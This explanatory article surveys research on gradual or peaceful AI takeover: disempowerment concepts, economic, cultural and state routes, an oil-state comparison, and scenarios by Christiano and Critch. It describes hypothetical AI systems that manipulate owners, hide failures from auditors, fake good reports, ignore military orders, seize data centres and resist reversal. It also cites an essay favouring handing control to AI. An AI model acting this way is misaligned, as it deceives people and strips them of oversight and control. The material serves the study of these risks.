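# Peaceful AI takeover scenarios and the case for slowing AI research

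## What is a peaceful AI takeover?

A peaceful AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems come to hold decisive power over a society without violence, a coup or open conflict. Companies, governments and ordinary people gradually hand work and decisions to AI systems, usually for sensible reasons, until people are no longer in control. The better-known fear is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems quickly seize control by force, hacking or deception while people try to stop them. Researchers disagree about how likely a peaceful takeover is, whether it would be bad, and whether slowing AI research would help prevent it.

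In a peaceful AI takeover, people would lose control to AI systems without being attacked. In a hypothetical country some decades from now, software and robots run the farms, the power grid and most of the factories. Company boards still meet, but they approve whatever their AI systems recommend, because companies whose boards kept overruling theirs went bankrupt. Parliament still votes on budgets, but AI systems draft them, and no member could check one even in a year. The shops are full and most people live comfortably on a state pension. If the voters wanted something quite different, though, it is not obvious whom they would tell. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a project that collects expert views on technology, thinks people might lose control of the world without noticing, and lists the jobs that could lead there if AI took them over, which are growing food, managing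 transport, running robot factories, advising governments, guiding armies and keeping people informed.

How worrying that country is depends partly on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define alignment relative to a particular party, so a system can be perfectly aligned to its developer and no help to anyone else. They also distinguish alignment from control. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but strong enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned one under control.

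Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Stories of sudden takeover tend to assume something close to it, but a peaceful loss of control may not require it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that AI behaviour far below that level can already reduce people's control. Compute is the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and developers are investing heavily because they expect this to continue. By early 2026, they had announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

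### Power, takeover and disempowerment

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that human disempowerment does not obviously follow from AI systems gaining enormous power. Much of the writing on takeover tries to show that AI systems could gain such power, and then treats disempowerment as the obvious result.

Bales follows earlier work on takeover in defining power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money, energy technology and computing. Philosophers distinguish power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they would not otherwise have done. Having power over people does not always disempower them. For example, a good basketball coach decides who trains and who plays, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate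 power-over.

With those terms in hand, the quick argument for disempowerment looks like this:

- When one party gains power, another party loses it.
- AI systems will gain power.
- So people will lose it.

The opening premise is true of domination, which requires a victim. But people usually expect AI systems to gain power because it is useful for almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to gain power-to, the ability to achieve goals, so the argument works only if "power" changes meaning partway through. One party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too.

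AI systems that gain power can still cause people to lose theirs, but only under certain conditions. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, so an AI system that acquires a great deal of them may leave people short. How much it acquires depends on its goals. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system whose task is to advise on one trade within the next minute with a system whose task is to make as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how. The first has little use for the world's resources, while the second could use all of them. Power over people depends on a further condition, which Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, in which the systems are strong enough to control people but weak enough to need human labour or be threatened by human interference. Bales also mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that many systems with modest goals would together produce the same result, which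 matters a great deal for a peaceful takeover.

Besides domination, Bales describes incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build decent daily lives (food, shelter, friendships, meaningful work), and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. For example, they might keep the Earth and flourish on it while AI systems turn the rest of the Milky Way into a civilisation of their own, leaving people with no say in nearly everything that happens from then on. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call that disempowerment, and cautions that the most radical forms of disempowerment require very strong assumptions about AI power, for which the case is speculative.

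Humans could also lose control without AI gaining it, as Chin and colleagues point out. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If AI-written material made it impossible to find out what a government was doing, voters would lose some of this ability, but no AI would gain it.

Bales uses "takeover" for AI systems actively seizing power. A peaceful takeover needs a wider definition, in which AI systems end up with decisive power however they got it. People are disempowered when they lose the ability to shape what happens to their society, whether or not they are harmed in other ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lack any realistic means of restoring their influence, so dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. By that standard, the country described above is not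 permanently disempowered if its parliament could switch the systems off and the country could cope without them. If switching them off would leave people without food within days, parliament has the formal power to do it but no realistic way to use that power.

Even when carefully defined, "disempowerment" covers very different worlds. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development and thinks a lawful transfer of power to AI systems would probably be good, raised this objection in the discussion under Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). The post introduced a paper in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett compared a world where people receive less than 1% of all income but live very well with one where AI systems keep people permanently poor and oppressed. He considers the first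 acceptable and more or less the default, and the second much worse and less likely. An argument that shows only that one of the two will happen does not justify the level of alarm that the second would. Dung conceded that the definition could have been clearer, but said that it mainly meant oppression or extinction and that both outcomes would be significant.

Barnett's complaint is fair, and there are now better terms for addressing it. The rich world probably involves disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, draw a similar distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy while their share of economic influence shrinks, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. These distinctions don't settle whether the rich world is acceptable. Share of income is also a poor measure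 of how much say people have in their society, since people with 1% of the income and a working vote might steer it more effectively than people with 30% and no vote.

### Three routes

People can lose influence to AI without any AI system planning it. In gradual disempowerment, this happens through many small steps, each of which makes sense to whoever takes it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has compared it to the fate of the English aristocracy in the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but a huge new source of wealth still grew up mostly without them. Duvenaud says much the same of kings who became figureheads, though that comparison is weaker, at least for England, where the crown lost a civil war and one king was executed.

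Another possibility is that AI systems want power, only in the sense that power would serve their goals, and get it lawfully. A system with the open-ended goal of making money has a use for property, contracts, staff and political allies, and it might obtain all of them legally. As Bales notes, it could direct human labour just by becoming rich and hiring people, which need not make their daily lives worse. Whether such a system would prefer lawful means to force is a separate dispute.

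A peaceful takeover could also happen because people deliberately hand control to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay replying to Kulveit and colleagues, argues for keeping this option open. It contends that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that aligned AI could be better on every count, and that refusing to hand over control therefore "could be a grave mistake". It also suggests that a handover could increase people's effective control of their situation, much as a patient may get more of what they want by trusting a good surgeon. The analogy is limited because a handover to AI, unlike surgery, might be permanent.

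Some peaceful takeovers do not fit the common division, described by Uuk and colleagues, between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, competition and trust lead people to delegate decisions until nobody can oversee them. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. An AI system that legally builds a business empire fits neither category well, because it pursues power but does not evade oversight.

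The border between drifting and choosing isn't always sharp either. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people voluntarily granting AI systems more and more power in a vicious cycle, even after developers have solved alignment to a given user. People choose to make each grant, but nobody decides how much power to hand over in total. A handover is deliberate only if someone makes that decision while refusing is still possible. The difference matters for prevention. Better alignment would help a good deal against AI systems that seek power for their own ends, and it would make a deliberate handover less risky. But it might do little against drift, which can happen while every system does exactly what its user asked.

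### What "peaceful" rules out

In a peaceful takeover, AI systems gain power without violence, coups or open illegality. They could still use deception, for example by misleading voters in a country where that is legal. They could also exploit dependence or apply pressure. Critics have long described lending and trade arrangements as instruments of power, and Bales cites such complaints about both the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank) and China's Belt and Road Initiative. AI systems might use economic pressure in the same way. Secret lawbreaking is a borderline case, because an undiscovered fraud provokes no open conflict but few people would call the result fair.

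A peaceful start also does not guarantee a good outcome for humans. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says humans would be unlikely to survive long once AI systems controlled the future and a growing share of its resources. The contributor to Imagining the Digital Future describes a scenario in which the population dwindles over a generation, and separately warns that the systems feeding and defending people might be less loyal than they seemed. Systems that already ran the farms and the armies would need very little force to kill the people who remained.

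### Where the idea comes from

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer, Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, claimed that people were creating their own successors by making machines more powerful and more self-regulating every day. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off, since the machines would depend on them for feeding, repair and reproduction. Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If that proved impossible, he concluded, then people were already enslaved and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". It is unclear how seriously to take the letter, which also describes vestigial organs on a tobacco pipe. Still, its reasoning is recognisably modern in treating people as having lost control once taking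 it back would do them too much harm. Butler returned to the theme in the novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited the novel the one time he mentioned losing control to machines.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Hans Moravec (1994), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast robots with human-level reasoning in the 2030s and fully automated companies around 2050. As robots displaced workers, money would accumulate with the owners until the majority voted to tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Only people could vote, and they would have human rights and antitrust rules written into the character of each company's software. People would therefore keep formal power over the companies. Their actual power would depend on alignment,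 because the built-in laws would have to hold in minds far beyond human ability, and Moravec expected that companies would sometimes interpret those laws creatively. Five years later, The Futurist (1999), describing Moravec's book *Robot*, wrote of a long, idyllic retirement in which people might have the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve, much like Butler's comparison with the horse and the dog.

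The scenarios that shaped AI safety research in the following years were mostly sudden ones. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, counts Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 work and Nick Bostrom's 2014 work among the accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. EA Crux Project's *Gradual AI Takeover* traces the gradual alternative to a 2019 post by the researcher Paul Christiano, which described both AI systems that pursue measurable targets instead of what people value and AI systems that gain influence while appearing helpful. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh later distinguished "decisive" from "accumulative" risk, and in January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment as a distinct danger. Jedlička thinks the newer scenarios largely overlook public resistance. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but people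 have argued, organised and resisted when faced with earlier technologies, and may start doing so well before the most capable AI arrives. Such resistance could halt the slide, but it could also mean that the takeover does not stay peaceful.

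## How could people lose control without a fight?

People could lose control without a fight if companies and governments stopped needing them. These institutions treat people tolerably well partly because people work, buy goods, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI systems did most of this instead, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues made this case in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

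- Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, mostly serve human interests, though far from perfectly.
- They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems run on human work and thought.
- Systems that run on AI instead will serve human interests less well.
- AI systems will probably win many of the key roles, in part because they can pursue a given target more ruthlessly than a person would.
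- When one system stops serving people, the others become more likely to follow.
- People could therefore lose influence over all of them, perhaps permanently. In the extreme case, humanity could die out.

None of these steps requires an AI to deceive anyone or seek power. The third step matters most, and it depends on a distinction between two kinds of control.

### Explicit and implicit control

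Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit from implicit control in *Position*, the version of their argument that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. People exercise explicit control on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They have implicit control because the system can't run without them. For example, a finance minister who wants more tax revenue in twenty years has a reason to fund schools now, even if no voter asks for them. Similarly, a general has to consider whether troops will obey an order to fire on a crowd.

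Explicit control, such as voting, also depends on implicit control, such as the state's need for human workers. If a government lost an election and refused to leave, it would need civil servants to keep working and soldiers to keep following orders, and some of them would refuse. If machines did those jobs, the election would still take place, but the result would be harder to enforce.

Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, made this point in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." This is too strong as a historical claim, since plantation owners needed enslaved people and treated them appallingly. Being needed protects people mainly when they can withhold their work by quitting, striking or leaving the country. Nor is being needed always necessary for a decent life. Few employers want retired people, but in rich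 democracies they live fairly well because they vote and because younger workers expect to retire one day. However, they live among a working majority that shares their interests, and no country has yet had a population that is almost entirely retired.

Replacing people is very dangerous if most of the decent treatment they get comes from their being useful, but less so if most of it comes from votes, laws and moral conviction.

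### The economy

Most adults can earn an income by selling their labour, and what they spend it on largely determines what companies make. If AI systems can do the same work for less, people lose their wages and, unless some other income replaces them, the influence they had through spending. Investors would also have less reason to pay for human skills, and Duvenaud expects them to ask why anyone should fund universities when machines offer a better return.

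Duvenaud thinks adults could end up in much the same position in the job market as twelve-year-olds are in now. He accepts part of economists' standard reply to fears of mass unemployment, that the amount of work isn't fixed. Even if machines were better at everything, it could be more efficient to leave some tasks to people and use the machines where their lead was greatest, so people should be employable at some wage. However, that wage might not cover food and rent, and employing people takes time and trouble as well as money. Employers don't hire twelve-year-olds who would work for a dollar an hour, and the law forbids them to. If adults were in the same position, a hospital that let a human surgeon operate would seem as irresponsible as one that let a child do it.

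Perhaps companies would hold back once they saw where this was going, since workers are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, use a simple economic model to explain why they might not. With the illustrative numbers from the paper, and a wage of 100, the reasoning goes like this:

- AI does a worker's job for 30, so the company that dismisses the worker saves 70.
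- The worker recovers 30 of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and loses the other 70.
- The worker would have spent half of that 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses sales of 35.
- If ten equal companies share the market, the company that dismissed the worker loses only 3.5 of those sales. Its rivals lose the rest.

Each further task a company automates is harder than the last. The company stops when the difficulty cancels the gain, so it automates a fraction (s − d/N)/k of its tasks, where s is the saving per task, d is the industry's lost sales per task, N is the number of companies and k measures how fast the difficulty rises. If the companies could decide together, they would count all the lost sales and choose (s − d)/k. With ten companies and d equal to half of s, each company automates 1.9 times as much as would be best for all ten. Foresight doesn't help,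 because a company's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. More competition makes the problem worse, and a monopolist would not have it because it would bear the whole loss.

The basic model exaggerates the loss of demand by assuming that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that relaxing this assumption doesn't remove the problem. Their worry differs from the fear of disempowerment, because companies in the model end up poorer and would welcome a way out. In a highly automated economy, companies might not even regret losing human customers, since they could sell chips, electricity and machinery to one another.

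People could still own the machines. If every AI system has an owner, its profits go to somebody, and humanity as a whole might be richer than ever. Duvenaud admits to having no decisive story about how people would lose this income. The worry is that owners who produce nothing, decide nothing and don't understand the business are in a weak position to defend their property. Ownership would also be very unequal. Someone who loses all their savings today can usually earn a living again, but if labour had no value, it is hard to see how they would recover. This inequality is a better argument that most people would lose out than that humanity as a whole would, because the owners would also be people, at least at first.

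### Culture

Culture here means the beliefs, customs, stories and values that people pass to one another. Researchers who study cultural evolution treat these as variants that compete to spread. A variant that badly harms the people who carry it tends to disappear along with their community, which has given cultures a weak tendency to suit human life. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and no longer exists. The example is imperfect, because a crusade and the Inquisition did much to destroy the sect.

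Until recently, culture also needed people to make it and pass it on. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how AI could take over these roles and so disempower people. In production displacement, human writers and musicians lose their audience and their living because AI systems can produce stories, music and analysis more cheaply and tailor them to each reader. In selection displacement, AI systems decide which ideas, songs and arguments reach people. Recommendation algorithms already do much of this. Sahoo considers participation displacement the most serious kind. In this kind, AI systems become the friends, therapists, mentors and debating partners with whom people work out what they believe. For example, if a teenager forms political opinions mostly by talking to a chatbot, other people have less influence on those opinions.

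AI-generated culture can also feed back into later models. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotionally volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users tried to provoke it, journalists wrote about it, and their articles were likely to end up in the training data of later models. Researchers then found that they could readily prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. Sahoo considers this a small-scale example of memetic capture. The episode is better evidence of feedback between models than of capture, since the public noticed Sydney at once and Microsoft restricted the chatbot within days. A slower change would be harder to spot. As *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) points out, models trained repeatedly on the output of other models represent the world less accurately, and the people who read that output may not notice.

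Sahoo argues that culture is the most dangerous of the three systems because people judge it by values they learned from it. People notice when they lose a job or when their vote stops mattering. But if their culture drifts away from what is good for them, their standards may drift too, and then they would not feel that they had lost anything.

This is plausible but hard to test. If people objected to AI-made culture, that would be evidence against capture, but if they were content, they might have been captured or might have good reason to like the culture. Television, the printing press and mass schooling also changed what people valued, and few people today want to change back. Sahoo answers that those technologies amplified human participation, whereas AI could replace it. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether the resulting values would be worse. Calling a change capture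 requires a view of what human flourishing is, and people have never agreed on one.

People also choose among AI systems, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how their preferences shape machine behavior. If users abandon a chatbot that flatters them, its developer has a reason to change it. This pressure helps people only to the extent that they choose what they would endorse on reflection. Duvenaud gives the example of short-form video, which many viewers regret watching. The makers know this too, but those who switch to more educational videos lose their audience. Giving each maker a perfectly aligned AI assistant would not change that, because the audience would be the same.

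### The state

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud thinks this need is the main reason Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three hundred years, because personal freedom and private property turned out to be best for growth. On this view, democracy spread partly because countries that educated and trusted their people grew richer and stronger than those that didn't. If machines did the work, a country could neglect its people and be just as strong.

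The change would affect tax revenue early. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI models, points out that taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue. It uses a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of the economy: L/(1 + eL), where L is labour's share of national income and e measures how readily taxable work shrinks. If e is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the maximum is about 46% of the economy when labour earns 60% of income, and below 10% when labour earns 10%.

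What happens next depends on where the AI companies are. Irwin and colleagues warn that governments will run short of money, but also that governments will live on taxes from AI and lose interest in their citizens. A single government is unlikely to face both problems fully at the same time. Governments that host the companies are more likely to stop depending on their citizens. If a country only buys AI services, the profits may go abroad, leaving its government unable to help its citizens even if it wanted to.

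Today, a would-be ruler has to persuade many commanders and troops. If someone claims on the radio to be the new president, Duvenaud notes, people can call soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. With a robot army, it might be enough to control the few accounts that give it orders. Duvenaud expects a long peaceful drift to end in something faster, such as a coup, because the drift would have removed the people who could have refused to take part.

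People might keep voting even after elections had stopped deciding much. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours a United States in which the candidate who promises the nicest material benefits wins, and people go along with this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone believes. In that scenario, a few people still hold power, rather than AI systems.

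Competition between countries makes it hard for any government to stop handing decisions to AI. If AI makes decisions faster and better, a government that insists on human ones falls behind its rivals. Duvenaud also thinks citizens without jobs would become harder to govern. If a state income were all they had, they could only get ahead by campaigning for a larger one, so many would become nearly full-time activists. Governments would be under constant pressure from whichever group was winning at the time, and would be tempted to reduce everyone's influence. This part of the argument is more speculative, since pensioners already depend on the state and campaign for higher pensions, and democracies have coped.

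### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their income from something other than their citizens' work. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, observed that governments with large oil revenues could grow without taxing anyone, which left them freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later scholars summarized this as "no representation without taxation". Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and they call oil's supposed harm to democracy the political resource curse. If oil can let a government ignore its people, AI might do the same.

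Irwin and colleagues give the bleakest version of the comparison, writing that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog have compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person, each ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who fear a revolt build welfare states to prevent one.

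The evidence that oil harms democracy is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Smith and Waldner reviewed five decades of research in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. Most published studies find that such a curse exists, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only under particular conditions, or a benefit. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. Oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while producing a lot of oil. Smith and Waldner conclude that the curse, if it exists, is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they suspect survivorship bias, which arises when analysts study only the cases that lasted. When they correct for it, they find no evidence of a curse.

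Governments that don't need their citizens' taxes don't always stop listening to them. Much seems to depend on the institutions a country has when the money arrives. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its people have done very well from it. This should somewhat reassure people in strong democracies, provided that AI revenue arrives slowly enough for their institutions to adapt.

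AI might free governments from depending on their people less than oil does, or more. Oil belongs to whoever controls the ground above it, whereas AI companies compete, and competition might pass much of the benefit to customers instead of leaving large profits for a government to live on. But oil replaces only tax revenue, and an oil state still needs human soldiers, police, doctors and clerks. Smith and Waldner recall the sociologist Theda Skocpol's argument that the Iranian revolution of 1979 happened because the Shah, relying on oil wealth, had never ruled in alliance with any social class. Oil freed him from needing Iranians' taxes but didn't protect him when they turned against his regime. A government with machines for police and soldiers might have that protection, and it would have less to fear from the kind of revolt that, according to Eibl and Hertog, made Oman's rulers generous.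 No oil state has been in that position, so the history of oil can't show what would happen.

### How failure spreads

When one system fails people, they normally use another to repair it. If companies cheat their customers, voters can elect a government that regulates them. If the government is corrupt, journalists can expose it and wealthy opponents can fund its rivals. So if people lost influence only in the economy, they might regain it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the systems could fail together, because economic power shapes political decisions and the stories people hear, and cultural changes affect how people vote and what they buy.

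Suppose that voters in some future country want to stop hospitals from replacing nurses with machines. The companies that make the machines now pay most of the country's taxes, so ministers worry about driving them away. The health ministry relies on AI systems to predict the effects of a ban and no longer employs anyone who could check the prediction. Voters ask their AI assistants about the issue, but the companies that run the assistants would lose money from a ban. The nurses could strike, but this would barely affect the hospitals. People can still legally vote, lobby, publish and strike, but each of these has less force because AI now does much of the work that people used to do.

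Sahoo thinks the loss of control would begin with culture. Distorted values would distort politics, and distorted politics would lead to poor regulation of the economy. That would speed up the adoption of AI, which would distort values further. Boycotts, public consultations and elections might not break the cycle, because people use them only when they see something wrong. As evidence, Sahoo argues that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and eroded trust in institutions. Researchers dispute how much of that the algorithms caused, so this evidence is weak. The cycle also doesn't obviously have to start with culture. A government that lost its tax base could set it off without values changing first.

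Duvenaud thinks the best reason for hope is that people would have AI advisers too. If those advisers were both capable and loyal, they could warn people that their influence was shrinking and suggest what to do about it. But he says this might not be enough, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as many did before the First World War. Governments might also stop citizens from having fully loyal AI. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI system should refuse to help build a bomb, but a government could also forbid it from helping to organise an effective protest. Ordinary people would then have restricted versions, while the government's own systems did whatever it told them.

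The links between the systems can help correct failures as well as spread them. A government that still answers to voters can tax AI companies, and a public that dislikes AI-made news can pay for journalism by people. Jedlička objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse, not feedback that would slow the process. The argument shows that failure could spread, but not that it would spread faster than people could respond, which would depend heavily on how quickly AI replaced them.

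### An economy in which people get richer and matter less

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year and pays 60 of them to humans. The other 40 go to companies, which reinvest them. AI then doubles the economy every year for five years, and by the end humans receive only 10% of the income.

| | At the start | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 100 | 3,200 |
| Income of humans | 60 | 320 |
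| Human share | 60% | 10% |
| Income outside human hands | 40 | 2,880 |

Human income has risen more than fivefold. If prices stayed the same and people shared the money reasonably evenly, nearly everyone would be far better off. Even quite unequal sharing would leave them better off. If the richest 1% took half of the 320, everyone else would still have 160 between them, compared with at most 60 before.

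Machines could make food, clothes and medicine very cheap, but they can't make more land, and people would have to bid for it against buyers with nine times their income. If land prices rose as fast as the economy, they would be 32 times higher, and 320 units would buy only as much land as 10 units did originally. People would be five times richer overall but could afford only one-sixth as much land. Duvenaud expects something like this, with a long, comfortable period followed by competition with machines for land or energy. By then, a family living on an acre might look indefensibly wasteful to everyone else, and an ordinary property tax could force them off it.

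The effect on power is harder to see in the table. Where money decides the outcome, humans used to outspend the rest of the economy by three to two, and now they are outspent nine to one. If each side spent 1% of its income on lobbying, humans would spend 3.2 units and the other side 28.8. A government that taxed all income at 30% would at first collect 18 of its 30 units from humans. Five years later it would collect only 96 of its 960 units from them, and could do without that revenue without much trouble.

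But votes don't shrink with income. If elections still worked, voters could require the government to tax the other 2,880 units a little more and give people the proceeds. An extra 10% would raise 288 units and nearly double human income, while leaving the rest of the economy more than sixty times its original size. People would receive the money only if they could still insist on it, or if whoever made the decision wanted them to have it.

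## What would a peaceful takeover look like as it happened?

To most people living through it, a peaceful takeover might look like good news, at least for the first few years. Several researchers and one government office have written scenarios that set out the events in order. These are most useful for testing whether the idea is coherent, because a writer who describes each step has to explain things that a general argument can leave out, such as why nobody switches the machines off. Scenarios are poor evidence of likelihood, because every added detail makes a story less probable, even if it makes the story easier to believe. Christiano (2019) concedes this in *What failure looks like*, the oldest of the stories below: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

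### Getting what you measure

Christiano's story begins with a weakness of training by trial and error, which works best for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn this way whether electing Alice would give Bob the kind of society he wants.

At first people are in charge, and they give AI systems targets that roughly match what they care about. Companies use AI to raise profits, police forces use it to reduce complaints, and legislators use it to satisfy constituents. Then the targets stop matching the real goals. Companies find it more profitable to manipulate customers and capture regulators than to improve products. Police systems reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding failures. Investors still own shares and try to use their profits to change the world,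 but their AI advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

People notice some of this, and for a while they fix it by choosing better targets and banning the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to repair, so AI systems take over the repairs too, and these also aim at something easy to measure. Meanwhile, people do get richer. Much of the public vaguely senses that something is wrong and supports reforms that are badly aimed. Educated opinion is divided, because what the AI systems do looks a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The last chance to turn back comes during the years of repairs, but nobody could say exactly when.

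In the second part of the story, some AI systems seek influence for their own ends. They start by being useful and looking harmless because that is the best way to gain it. Once society depends on them too heavily to recover if many failed together, a war or natural disaster might set off a collapse. Christiano also describes "bloodless revolutions". For example, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They would try to respond, but their response would depend on the same machines.

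In the comments under the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that its wording misled readers into thinking that robot armies never seize control. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year, because technology would be advancing so fast. He had focused on the period before it because people could still do something about the problem then. Shulman also doubted that this earlier period could last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose nearly everything else. If that is right, the long, comfortable decline that many readers took from the post would be only a brief stage. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

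*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano wrote in 2021, gives a much fuller picture of what people would see. AI systems design and run factories, invest money and choose weapons for the army. Nobody can judge whether a factory design is good, so people judge by results. The products sell, savings grow, and the cities survive in war games. There are some early failures:

- An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme.
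- A factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter that brought in no real revenue.
- In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that everything looks fine.

People fix these problems with penalties, more cameras and audits of the auditors. At this stage they could still shut everything down, and many are frightened enough to want to. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and the new houses and products are very good. Later, people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. Their AI watchdogs can always produce something scary, so people stop listening. Investigators who take a factory apart can't work out what the components are for.

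This story ends violently. Machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while the official reports still show good news. Christiano made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected, to see whether things could still go wrong.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he explained why reversal gets harder with time. He compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. By then, AI systems would be doing nearly everything in the world. They wouldn't want the change reversed, and together they could stop anyone from reversing it.

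### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario with no central villain. Technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable business decisions, and managers discover that it can manage their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another. They work in materials, construction and utilities, and include manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, most of its companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

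Shareholders, boards and governments are still officially in charge. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so most people have little to complain about. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records they can follow. Board members begin to wonder whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts can't help much, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, who are doing very well. When people finally agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to everyone's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies no longer need to appease anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, until people can't survive.

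Critch then changes the details to see whether the ending changes. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments do nothing because they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The last real chance to shut it down therefore came earlier, when doing so would have been only expensive and unpopular.

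Competition pushes every version of the scenario toward the same ending, whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up. Fixing or closing a single company would do little, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

Competition explains why people stop working in this story, but it doesn't by itself explain why companies that people own would make the planet uninhabitable. A company whose AI was loyal to its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient as the others, and its shareholders need air and water. Critch partly explains this by making the companies misaligned, with true objectives that are opaque patterns left over from the software's early training. The rest could be an ordinary pollution problem, in which no single company gains much by cutting its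 own small share. But governments have restricted pollution before, so this explanation also requires that they have lost the power to do it.

### Growing rich within the law

AI systems might also take over most of the economy while leaving the legal system intact. Suppose that AI as capable as the smartest people becomes cheap, and companies hand most of their work to millions of AI systems within a few years. The systems' goals are close to human flourishing but diverge from it in unusual conditions. People might not notice this, or might notice and not mind, because they could rely on the systems' work without believing that the systems cared about them.

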